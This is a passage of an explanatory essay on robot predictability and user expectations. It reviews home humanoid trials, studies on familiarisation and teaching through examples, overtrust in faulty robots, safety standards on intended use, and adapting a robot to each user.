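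A better argument for the predictability of general-purpose robots is that the user has only one set of signals and one style of movement to learn. What she learns while the robot folds towels may help her when it lays the table. If the robot is a humanoid, she also has a lifetime's experience of how people move. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that people adjust their speed to the difficulty of a movement. A humanoid that keeps the same speed through easy and difficult stretches, or hesitates for no clear reason, can undermine its partner's trust and comfort. The paper's experiment involved one robot, one operator and one reaching and pointing task, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how much a human style of movement helps. The human form could also make a robot harder to predict, since viewers in Dragan and Srinivasa's first study became hesitant when a human arm moved only slightly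 oddly.

Companies that argue for general-purpose robots and those that argue for single-purpose ones both have a commercial interest in the question. Figure, which makes humanoids, says in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that the same machine can move from industrial logistics to household chores. *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to help Figure collect training data. Steve Cousins, chief technology officer of the delivery-robot maker Relay Robotics, told ASME that it is a mistake to start from a general design. He prefers to start with the simplest machine that does something useful and add to it.

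### Home humanoids in late 2026

In September 2026, Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes it had never entered. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 per cent), according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent.

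Figure ran the test itself, but its scoring was strict. According to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, and a single safety intervention counted as a failure. It had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees progress in the results but a substantial gap between them and dependable housework.

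For an owner who wants to know whether the bed will be made, 56 per cent is close to the least predictable success rate possible. The 9 per cent version is more predictable, because she can expect it to fail. If each of three chores succeeds 56 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be done on about 18 per cent of days.

The company 1X offers its humanoid robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators steering it at first. Its hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, notes that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. By November, 1X was selling NEO with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it couldn't yet do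 alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a press assessment that it needed an operator for most tasks.

A remote operator makes a robot harder to predict, because observers need to know whether the operator or the software is in control. The two may reach for the same cup in different ways, and the operator can notice and understand things that the software can't. Someone who has watched NEO step around a dog under human control may wrongly expect it to do the same under software control.

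Other home humanoids are further off. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the start-up Tuesday Labs is taking deposits on a two-legged home robot called Voxel, with US deliveries due in 2028 or later, although Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign. The co-president of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its humanoid to be in homes in one to two years, according to *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids of all kinds shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to the news site HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Makers of home humanoids have not disclosed how many they have shipped.

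### When a robot looks more capable than it is

People guess what a robot can do from its appearance. Arshad Hisham, whose company makes a home robot, told ASME that people expect a robot with eyes to see and a robot that speaks to understand them. MIT Technology Review's *Friendly Machines* (2013), an essay by a research scientist, warned that looking too human could make it harder for a robot to deal with people, because they would expect it to be as clever as they are. It suggested that robots might behave more like service dogs, which people understand without sharing a language.

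Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, studied how a robot's appearance affects the explanations people expect from it. Each of 180 people in the UK saw a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, a machine-like robot with a single arm; Nao, which is moderately humanlike; or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. They all read the same description of an autonomous household robot and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each of ten actions, such as making coffee at a certain time.

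Of the explanations people gave, 64 per cent for HSR, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine referred to something the robot had perceived, knew or wanted. The more human the robot looked, the less often people explained an action by saying that the user had asked for it. This could affect how easily people predict what a robot will do. Someone who thinks a robot acts only on instructions can work out its goal from what people have told it, but if she thinks it also acts on its own wishes and observations, she has many more goals to consider.

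The effect of appearance was small, and Kopecka and Such tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests. The high figure for the plainest robot may be more important. The word "autonomous" in the description may have been enough to make people think of a mind. If so, a machine-like body would only partly prevent wrong expectations.

Wrong expectations can also lead to overtrust. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable. They argue that overestimating a robot is worse than underestimating it, because it can lead to unexpected physical contact, whereas underestimating a robot only means missing out on what it can do. They also criticise companies for using expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully chosen videos to sell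 home robots, since these win trust before anyone has seen what the robot can do. Tuesday Labs has a former Pixar animator advising on Voxel's personality.

People are usually less likely to misunderstand a single-purpose robot. Nobody expects a vacuum cleaner without arms to catch a falling child. But its designers could undo this advantage by painting eyes on the front, because some owners would probably then assume it could see their pets.

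### General machines with declared modes

A general-purpose robot could gain some of the benefits of a single purpose by doing one declared kind of task at a time. For example, a humanoid in laundry mode could show "laundry" on a chest panel, and its software could block every other job until someone changes the mode. If the panel is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who reads it has the same strong prior as the observer in the numerical example. Similarly, someone who has opened a spreadsheet doesn't have to think about everything else the computer could run.

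The prior is reliable only if the observer knows which mode the robot is in. If she misses the change from laundry to cooking, she is as badly off as the observer who expected the usual bottle, and a plain reach may leave her 90 per cent sure of the wrong goal. The robot therefore needs to make a change of mode much more noticeable than the mode itself, perhaps by stopping and making a sound. Such warnings would annoy people if they came every few minutes, so this design suits long tasks better than a mixture of short ones.

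A list of approved tasks is a looser restriction. The owner or manufacturer decides which jobs the robot may do, and the robot can switch between them freely. This rules out the most dangerous goals but does less to make the robot's next action clear. With 20 tasks on the list, an observer could still have 20 possible goals to consider, and so be only 10 per cent sure halfway through the reach. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* predicts that remote experts will eventually approve exceptions instead of doing the chores themselves. People in the room would then see the robot stop and wait for an answer, and would need some sign of what it was waiting for.

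NIST also sees a benefit in controls that adapt to the task. In theory, these should be more useful than controls designed to cover every task at once, but the robot would have to be aware of its user and surroundings to adapt them properly.

Software restrictions leave the robot's body unchanged. A humanoid in laundry mode still has the strength to knock someone over and looks as if it could help them up. A software fault could also let it leave that mode, whereas a stairlift stays on its rail even if its software fails.

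### Intended use in standards and law

Safety engineers also need a stated purpose, because they can't assess a machine's risks without knowing what it will do. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, bases risk assessment on the intended use (the use described in the manufacturer's instructions) and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to consider both. The FDA reviews a medical device for a particular intended use, so a real humanoid could not get the blanket approval that Radka and colleagues asked people to imagine.

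Pagliarani and colleagues say that anyone who claims a robot is safe should specify its users, task and environment, the kinds of contact it may make, and any training or protective equipment the claim assumes. The limits on force depend on these details. A push that is harmless against an adult's forearm could be dangerous near a premature baby's head, and they say use there would require separate evidence.

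The maker of a single-purpose robot has to prepare one such case. The maker of a humanoid that did all eight tasks in the Washington studies would need eight, and would also have to consider the 56 possible switches from one task to another. Some of these switches bring hazards that neither task has alone. For example, a robot that goes straight from chopping vegetables to helping someone dress could still be holding the knife.

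Even when a robot is built for one purpose, people may treat it in ways its designers didn't intend. On the first day Relay's delivery robot was used in a hotel, its designers looked through its cameras and saw the bare toes of a three-year-old who had come to hug it. They also learned that drunk people would try to knock the robot over, and would then usually try to pick it up again. Hugging isn't an intended use of a delivery robot, but after that first day Relay could foresee it.

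A humanoid has a much wider range of foreseeable misuse than a single-purpose robot. If it can carry a basket of washing upstairs, somebody will ask it to carry a toddler or will lean on it for support. The manufacturer can write in the manual that the robot is for laundry only, but visitors and children won't have read it and will judge what the robot is for by its hands.

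## Teaching users what to expect

People can learn how a robot moves by watching it. A manual can tell them what the robot is for, but few could learn from a page of text which way its arm will swing as it reaches for a cup. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use the term familiarisation for showing people how a robot moves in various situations so that they learn to predict its motion. Roboticists more often have the robot learn from movements that people demonstrate, but beginners find it hard to give good demonstrations, and the calculations become impractical for an arm with many joints. If familiarisation works, the robot can keep its own criterion for choosing motions, and people will come to expect the motions that result.

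### Learning by watching

In the first of three experiments, the robot HERB reached for a bottle on a table with its right arm. Dragan and Srinivasa marked out a grid of 15 bottle positions, 15 centimetres apart. They kept two positions for testing and used videos of reaches to the other 13 for training, starting with the simplest. They recruited 25 people online and told them to study the videos and try to learn how the robot moved. Studying in this way is more like taking a class than casually watching a robot in a shared kitchen.

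Everyone took the same test of six reaches before and after the lesson. For each reach, they looked at a picture of the robot and the bottle, spent a minute imagining the movement, and described it. They then watched three videos of HERB moving in different ways and picked the one they had expected, or none. Only one video showed the movement HERB would actually make. In each of the others, the hand or elbow was at some point at least 20 centimetres from its true position, enough to matter to a person standing nearby. The researchers never revealed the answers.

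People picked the real movement 62 per cent of the time before the lesson and 77 per cent afterwards. Picking a video at random would have given 33 per cent. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion natural if people can predict it before they have seen the robot move, so HERB's reaches were fairly natural even before the lesson.

Two of the six test reaches came from the lesson, and people got 84 per cent of those right afterwards. They also improved on two reaches with a familiar bottle position but a new starting pose or an extra obstacle. They did not improve on the two reaches to bottle positions they had never seen. With so few reaches of each type, the differences between types were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it is a problem, because people left the lesson confident that they could predict the robot (5.76 out of 7) and equally confident that the examples would help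 them in new situations.

### Motion that people find hard to learn

For the second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa changed HERB's cost function so that the robot moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, contrary to how people reach. They ran the same lesson and test with new participants and kept the results of 24. Accuracy started at 34 per cent, about the level of guessing, and rose to only 48 per cent.

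In some of the test reaches, one of the wrong videos showed the more natural movement from the first experiment. People learned something about the robot from the lesson, and correct answers on these reaches rose from 29 to 43 per cent. But they also kept their idea of how an arm should move, and 48 per cent of answers after the lesson still favoured the natural movement, which none of the 13 examples had shown.

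Longer lessons didn't improve accuracy in a comparison of groups of 25 people who saw 13, 21 or 29 examples. The group that saw 29 did worse, even on reaches that had appeared in the lesson. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that these people may have given up remembering particular reaches and formed a less accurate general rule. The extra examples may also have confused them, or the drop may be due to chance, since it was statistically significant in one analysis but not quite in another.

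A designer therefore can't choose any convenient motion and expect people to get used to it. The conditions were also favourable, with one robot, one kind of reach and people who were trying to learn. The test beforehand may also have helped by showing them what to look for.

### Standing too close

In the third experiment, the researchers asked sixteen people to stand next to the real HERB robot, as close as they could while still feeling confident that its arm would not hit them during a reach. Marks on the floor every 5 inches (about 13 centimetres) showed how far away they stood. Half of the participants then watched the natural motion on video and the other half watched the less natural one, and everyone chose a place to stand again.

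Before the lesson, people stood about 84 centimetres from the arm on average, within its reach of 114 centimetres. One person stood only 51 centimetres away. After the lesson, people stood 19 centimetres closer on average. Dragan and Srinivasa treat this as a rise in comfort, although people's ratings of their own comfort started near the top of the scale and hardly changed.

Eight of the 16 now stood closer than was safe for the reach HERB was about to make, five of them in the natural group and three in the other. This is overtrust, which means trusting the robot more than it deserves. The effect of the lesson on overtrust fell just short of statistical significance. Such an effect could easily occur, though, because the average distance people chose was almost exactly the minimum safe distance. When people's guesses scatter evenly around the edge of the danger zone, about half of them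 will stand inside it. If the guesses follow a bell curve with the spread seen in the experiment, people would have to stand about 30 centimetres further back on average for only one in 20 to be too close.

The instruction to stand as close as possible encouraged people to leave little margin for error, and they had to translate what they saw on a screen into distances in a room. Both conditions probably made people overtrust the robot more than they would in a kitchen. Still, a lesson that teaches people where the arm normally goes should also teach them to leave a margin for the times when it goes somewhere else.

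Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it might prevent overtrust. But people who knew nothing about HERB's motion were already standing well within its reach. Unfamiliarity made them somewhat more careful, but not enough for a designer to rely on it.

### Choosing what to show

Choosing better examples may help users when adding more does not. A self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether its software favours caution or speed, so a passenger could watch it for an hour without learning how it will merge in heavy traffic. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for a robot to choose the situations that reveal most about its objectives.

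They describe the car's objective by a set of weights, written θ (the Greek letter theta), on features such as distance from other cars, changes of speed and sharpness of turns. The passenger considers many possible sets of weights, and her belief in each one changes as she watches:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Here ξ₁ to ξₙ are the car's movements in the examples so far. This is Bayes' rule again, with the robot's general objective in place of its goal on one occasion. The algorithm calculates how the car would drive in each available situation and picks the one that would most increase her belief in the true weights. It repeats this until it has ten examples or no further example would help.

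Suppose the passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious, balanced or bold, and it is actually balanced. The car has to merge into the right-hand lane.

| Situation in the right-hand lane | Cautious car | Balanced car | Bold car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Merges at once | Merges at once | Merges at once |
| Another car, with a wide gap in front of it | Merges behind | Merges ahead | Merges ahead |
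| Another car, with a narrow gap in front of it | Merges behind | Merges behind | Merges ahead |

The empty-lane example leaves her belief in "balanced" at one third, because all three cars would do the same there. If she sees the car merge ahead into a wide gap, she can rule out "cautious", and her belief rises to a half. If she then sees it merge behind when the gap is narrow, she can rule out "bold", and only "balanced" is left. The algorithm would pick only those two examples.

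### What people conclude from examples

A perfect reasoner could rule out any objective that would have produced even a slightly different path. For such a learner, the algorithm chose a single example, in which every other candidate set of weights would have changed the car's path at least slightly. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues modelled learners who reason approximately. In one model, the learner keeps an objective in mind unless its best path is more than a certain physical distance from the path she saw. In others, she compares paths by how well they serve the objective, or by whether the car merges ahead or behind. In some models, a mismatch makes an objective less likely without ruling it out.

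The researchers tested these lessons with a simulated car that could meet one other vehicle in 21,216 motorway scenes. They recruited 191 people online and kept the results of 161. After the examples, each person looked at six new scenes and predicted which of four paths the car would take. The score was the person's confidence, counted as negative if the prediction was wrong.

People who saw the lesson from the model with the physical distance scored highest, and significantly higher than those who saw the single example meant for a perfect reasoner. But the researchers picked this model after seeing the scores, which probably exaggerates its advantage, and most of the other models' lessons were no better than the single example. The number of examples was almost unrelated to how well people did (a correlation of 0.03), much as in the experiment with 13, 21 and 29 reaches.

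Huang and colleagues then compared the lesson with ordinary exposure by showing another group eight random scenes, like those a passenger might happen to see. People shown the selected examples did better, but not significantly. Looking for the reason, the researchers noticed that people who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to think it always merged ahead. When it was about to merge behind, their predictions were worse than those of people who had seen no merging at all.

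The equation doesn't account for this mistake. It predicts that someone who has seen only the wide gap in the small example will still consider the bold and balanced cars equally likely, but real passengers seem to jump from one observation to a rule. The researchers therefore required each lesson to include at least one example of every strategy, such as merging ahead and merging behind. With this requirement, the best lesson did significantly better than random scenes, while random scenes chosen to cover every strategy did not. A difference that large would occur by chance 4.9 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5, and the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons. The evidence for covering every strategy is stronger than the evidence for the particular model of the learner, because people's scores on each kind of scene closely followed the number of helpful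 examples (a correlation of 0.83).

### Contrasting examples

Variation theory, from research on classroom teaching, offers another explanation for the limits of watching. According to the theory, people learn the boundaries of a concept by seeing some things change while others stay the same, and they also need to see what the concept excludes. A child who has seen only green apples might think that all apples are green and that a pear is an apple.

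In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues applied this to a robot arm that moved one joint at a time, starting at the wrist. Few people would expect this motion, so it was a hard case for familiarisation. One group watched 14 videos of the arm, each showing it reach for a different place. A second group saw only seven of those reaches, each beside a wrong version that started at the shoulder, with the correct one labelled. A third group had no lesson. All three groups then looked at six reaches in three versions, wrist-first, shoulder-first and natural, and chose the one they thought the robot would make.

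| Group | People | All reaches | Reaches seen in the lesson | New reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 18 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Correct examples only | 19 | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Correct and wrong examples | 21 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Without a lesson, people almost always chose the natural motion. Correct examples alone brought accuracy to about the level Dragan and Srinivasa found for their less natural motion. The group that saw contrasting examples did better still. Its lead was not statistically significant over all six reaches, but it was significant on new reaches, which matter more because an owner can't watch every reach in advance.

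The test gave the contrast group an advantage, because one of its two wrong answers was the shoulder-first motion, which that group had already seen labelled as wrong. They could rule it out from memory without understanding the robot's motion. A test with a kind of wrong motion that neither group had seen would be fairer. Even so, the result fits what happened with the car, where people also made mistakes because their examples never showed the limits of a habit.

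A fixed lesson can't correct a misunderstanding that its designer didn't foresee. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a teaching loop in which people watch demonstrations, predict the robot's path in a new scene and get feedback. One lesson covers how many extra steps a robot will take to avoid crossing mud. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), Lee, Simmons and Admoni use people's answers in such a loop to estimate their current beliefs and choose the next demonstration accordingly. This reduced the regret in people's answers by 43 per cent compared with a baseline method. Regret is how much worse an answer is than the robot's choice, judged by the robot's objective.

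*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to choose demonstrations based on which other paths a learner probably has in mind. Its measure of test difficulty matched people's accuracy and confidence, but introducing the task's relevant features in stages, an idea borrowed from teaching, had no effect.

### Showing what the robot can't do

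All these lessons are about what a robot will do when things go well. People also need to know what it can't do, and they learn little about that from a robot that simply stops, because it may have failed before anyone could tell what it was attempting.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed motion that shows both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the planner calculates which way the hand would have moved had the lift succeeded. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and moves its elbow, shoulder and base as far as they will go in that direction, so the elbow rises while the cup stays on the table. It then moves back and repeats the attempt twice. Each attempt is faster than the movement back, because people in an earlier test had found this timing clearest.

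The researchers showed 120 people online a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. In the comparison videos, the robot backed away and returned to the point of failure the same number of times. Of four possible goals, 95 per cent of people ranked the right one first after the new motion, compared with 60 per cent after the repeated failure. They also understood the cause better, ranking the true one second on average instead of third among five options, such as a software crash or waiting for permission. The motion helped most with pushing, because a hand on a cup already suggests lifting.

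People also rated the robot as more trustworthy with the new motion. That could be a good sign, since they had just learned something true about its limits, but they may have found a struggling robot appealing. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people could generalise from a failure to other tasks, but they did not test whether someone who had seen the robot fail with a heavy cup could guess whether it could lift a chair.

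The method works only when the robot's hand can't move something, and can't show that a robot has failed to notice a glass or doesn't recognise a step. People also tend to assume that a robot sees as wide an area as they do, so they may expect it to know about a cup outside its view. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) proposes four ways to display the edge of the robot's view in augmented reality, some attached to its eyes or head and others drawn in the space where it is working.

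### Situations where a mistake matters

A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need to know what it would do at every moment. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people only the critical states, the situations in which the robot's choice of action makes a large difference. One way to find them is to compare the value of the best action with the average value of all the actions:

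$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of how well things will turn out if it takes action a in situation s, |A| is the number of actions, and t is a threshold. Suppose a car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. On an empty road, the values of these actions might be 8, 10 and 9. The average is 9, so the best action is only 1 better than average. Behind a car that has just braked hard, the values might be 10, −50 and −80. The average is −40, so the best action is 50 better than average. With a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical.

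Seeing the robot's estimates is useful partly because they may be wrong. A passenger might decide not to ride in a car that treats an empty pedestrian crossing as an emergency, or that accelerates in a situation it correctly treats as critical. If the car's critical states never include pedestrians away from crossings, she should be ready to take over when she sees one.

In a test with 72 people and a robot that played the video game Pong, participants readily noticed a wrong move, which lowered their trust and made them want to take control more often. They were much less sensitive to gaps in the set of critical states they were shown. When the set left out balls for which the paddle had to move up at once, their ratings of the robot hardly fell. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set said they would take over in a critical situation, although they had just watched the robot handle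 a similar one correctly.

A second study compared two driving programs, one with more training than the other. They crashed at similar rates, once every 700 simulation steps for the better program and once every 640 for the worse, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each program, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who saw the critical states chose to take control from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one. They also reported less trust in the worse program, but that difference was not significant.

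Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control of either program. This is useful if they had been interfering needlessly, but a clearer view of how a robot behaves evidently increases people's trust even when the robot is poor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method demands a lot of users, who must know the task well enough to spot an error and infer what the examples have left out.

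Users would have less to remember if a robot warned them when it failed. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the report of a 2023 seminar, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues compare two systems for telling a vehicle where it is. One works 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures. The other works 95 per cent of the time but detects 95 per cent of its failures, so it fails without warning 0.25 per cent of the time. A person could work more safely with the second system, provided that she knows what the warning means and has time to respond.

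### People who obeyed a faulty robot

People who know that a robot is unreliable may not act on that knowledge. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment with a visibly faulty home robot that Pagliarani and colleagues cite as evidence of overtrust. Forty people each came to a real house belonging to the University of Hertfordshire to have lunch with a supposed friend, who was out, and met the friend's robot instead. For some, the robot moved smoothly and did as they asked. For others, it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove off in the wrong direction.

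The robot then made four odd requests. It asked each visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop. Finally, it gave them the password to log in. People who had seen the faults rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked, and the difference was not significant. People's willingness did depend significantly on whether they could undo the action.

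*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), by the same researchers, looks at how participants explained their behaviour. Of the 40 participants, 26 gave answers the researchers classed as "autopilot mode", for example, that they had noticed the request was odd but followed it anyway. Six expressed regret. Eight said they wouldn't normally have done it, or mentioned they were taking part in an experiment. The true number may be higher, because nobody asked about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. People who obey because they assume a university won't let them do real harm are trusting the university more than the robot.

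We therefore can't infer from the experiment how many people would pour juice into a plant at a friend's house. It is more useful as evidence of what a lesson has to achieve. These people had watched the robot make mistakes, and their ratings show that they had drawn the right conclusion. From a questionnaire alone, the researchers would have judged the lesson a success. A course for robot owners should therefore include practice in refusing a request and stopping the robot, and instructors should assess owners by what they do.

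Salem and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning robot that might remind a person with dementia to take the same dose of medicine several times. That person may not be able to learn to question the robot, so someone else would have to question it, or the robot would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the person.

### Manuals, training and first sessions

Fisher and colleagues want companies to provide thorough manuals and training programmes, and to be open about what their robots can and can't do. The seminar's working group on predictability placed user education at deployment, when a robot is about to enter service. It also saw education as a way to bring people with different expectations to the same level.

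To study how people use a manual without a teacher, Cakmak and Takayama left 30 people alone with a two-armed robot and a user manual. The participants had no instruction beforehand and had to program the robot by talking to it and moving its arms. Most buyers of a home robot could be in a similar position. A manual is useful for looking up facts, such as the heaviest load the robot can carry, but the familiarisation experiments suggest that even an hour of well-organised videos would leave people unsure about the robot's movements.

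Pagliarani and colleagues propose a more demanding approach, which they call capability onboarding. Users would experience the robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, people now mostly learn these limits by chance. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, discover what the system can't do when it fails during their first few drives. The researchers haven't tested their proposal, but the experiments on teaching suggest that a good session would show users each of the robot's main strategies, with examples of what it will and won't do. Users would also predict the robot's next movement, find out whether they were right, and rehearse what to do when it fails.

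Research laboratories already do something like this. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026), people steered a robot remotely. Before using each set of controls, they practised five short exercises, such as switching cameras and allowing for the size of the robot's body. Training usually took about 10 minutes and ended only when a person had completed at least four of the five. According to the paper, this reduced unsafe or confused use, though people could still improve with practice afterwards. A standard like this suits an owner's first session better than a fixed time, since some people need longer than others. However, the ability to foresee a robot's mistakes is harder to test than the ability to switch cameras.

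A user's first session with a robot should show how often it really fails. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study of robots in care work in which one brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. A session full of smooth handovers could easily do the same, even if the robot is unreliable. Users need to know whether it grasps a cup successfully 60 or 90 per cent of the time to decide when to keep a hand under the cup.

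Manufacturers have a commercial reason to leave failures out of what they teach users, which is an argument for an outside requirement, at least for robots that lift people or handle medicines. Salem and colleagues ask what compulsory training or a licence for home robots should cover, and point out that cars need regular safety tests while robots sold for the home do not.

### What education can and can't do

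Training can reach the people who buy a robot or work beside it, and employers can require it, but not everyone who meets a robot will have been trained. A nurse may have taken a course on the hospital's robot, but a patient's grandson has not. Robohub reports an experiment by Serena Booth, who also worked on the study of contrasting examples, in which a knee-high robot tried to get into a student residence. People who met it on their own let it in 76 per cent of the time when it was delivering cookies. One person ran away and called security when the robot spoke. None of these people expected to meet a robot, so no course would have prepared them.

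Fisher and colleagues suggest that governments pay for public campaigns about the benefits and risks of robots. A campaign might teach people not to assume that a robot has permission to be where it is, but it is unlikely to teach them how a particular model turns at a kerb. The working group also warns that a robot in a public place can be too predictable, because people who know exactly how it will react may find it easier to bully.

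What people learn also fades. Dragan and Srinivasa; Huang, Held and colleagues; and Horter and colleagues all tested people right after the lesson, so their results are best taken as an upper limit on what someone would remember a month later. In a workplace, trained staff leave and new ones arrive, and a software update can make an old lesson wrong. Education therefore has to continue for as long as the robot is in use, and the refresher sessions need funding.

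Teaching also takes the user's time. Participants in the first familiarisation experiment spent an average of 50 minutes on one robot making one kind of reach. Even if only half of that was the lesson, the owner of a home robot with 20 tasks would need more than eight hours of lessons at the same rate, and would still often be wrong about what it was going to do. Some of what she learned about one task would help with the next, but the poor results for unfamiliar positions are a reason not to count on that.

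The more serious objection is that companies can use training as an excuse not to fix a design. If an arm sweeps through the space where people stand, a company could make it slower, pad it or change its path. Putting a warning in a training video is cheaper, and after an accident the company could say that the victim had seen it. ISO 12100, the machinery safety standard, guards against this by requiring designers to remove a hazard if they can, then add guards or other protection, and use instructions only for the risk that remains. The same order makes sense for predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people learn natural motion better than odd motion, so improving the motion first also makes the teaching more effective.

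Education is still worthwhile because people will form beliefs about a robot whether or not anyone teaches them. An owner who skips the first session might see ten successful handovers and no failures in the first week. She may conclude that the robot never drops anything, just as Huang and colleagues' participants decided from a few examples that a car always merges ahead. In a planned session, she can see the robot drop a cup on the first day, when the cup is plastic, the water is cold and someone is there to explain what happened.

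## Learning what an individual user expects

A planned first session can teach every owner the same things about a robot, but owners start with different expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa's five interviewees each imagined a different reach for HERB, so any one motion would have surprised at least four of them. Averaging their answers wouldn't have helped. For example, if half the people in a house expect a robot to go round a table to the left and half expect it to go to the right, the average path would hit the table.

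Adaptation means changing a robot's behaviour to fit what a particular person expects or prefers. In *Trajectory Optimization for Predictable and Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa recognised early on that this would involve customising C, the cost function a person expects the robot to minimise, to each user.

People also differ in what they expect of machines other than HERB. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) reports that users of one dialogue system had different and sometimes contradictory expectations of what they could type and how it would answer. Even a moment's experience with a machine can make one person's expectations differ from another's. In *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024), passers-by who had once seen a robot move expected it to react to them every time after that, and some thought it was broken when it didn't. Someone who hadn't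 seen it move might not have expected a reaction.

### Expecting something and wanting it

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish what a person wants a robot to do from what she expects it to do. A robot that doesn't vacuum while its owner is asleep may be meeting her wish for quiet, or matching her belief that nobody would design a robot to vacuum at night. The wish and the belief agree here, but they can differ. An owner whose robot bumps into her chair every evening expects the bump but would rather do without it, so she would be pleased and surprised if it stopped.

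Chakraborti and colleagues think the difference between the behaviour people expect and the behaviour they would like may not matter for planning software, which has to reconcile its own model with the person's in either case. It does matter in experiments, because people asked to label the behaviour they expect may instead label the behaviour they would like. Chakraborti and colleagues think two earlier experiments, one of them led by Kulkarni, were noticeably open to this mistake.

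Most research on personalised robots is about preferences. The robots that *PARAssist* (2026) surveys learn what people like from examples given in words, from demonstrations, or by watching them do their share of a task such as making pizza. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) calls it "personalisation" when the robot builds a lasting model of one person, and "customisation" when that person chooses the settings.

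A preference can turn into an expectation. Once an owner has told her robot to keep coffee away from her laptop, she expects it to do so. If it ignores her, it becomes harder to predict as well as more annoying. She may be less sure whether it will also keep coffee away from her phone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) notes that a correction may fix a robot's behaviour immediately, but a change in the surroundings can then expose a new mismatch. In its user study, people typed corrections to make a simulated arm match a preference that the researchers had chosen, such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee. The study therefore tests whether a robot can learn from ordinary language, but not whether it can learn what a particular person expects.

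### Updating on a correction

A robot that adapts to its user repeatedly collects evidence from her, fits a model of the behaviour she expects, plans a movement with that model, and revises the model when she reacts. The evidence may be a demonstration, a push on the robot's arm, a press of the stop button, a rating or a spoken remark.

Suppose a home robot carries laundry past the armchair where its user reads. It considers two hypotheses, that she expects the shortest path or that she expects a wide berth, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She pushes it away from the chair. The robot's model gives such a push a probability of 0.2 if she expects the shortest path and 0.7 if she expects a wide berth, so by Bayes' rule

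$$P(\text{wide berth} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.78$$

A second push like the first raises the probability to 0.92, and the robot starts to plan wider paths.

The second step assumes that the two pushes are separate pieces of evidence. If she pushed the robot away twice in one evening because a dog was asleep by the chair, the second push adds little evidence to the first.

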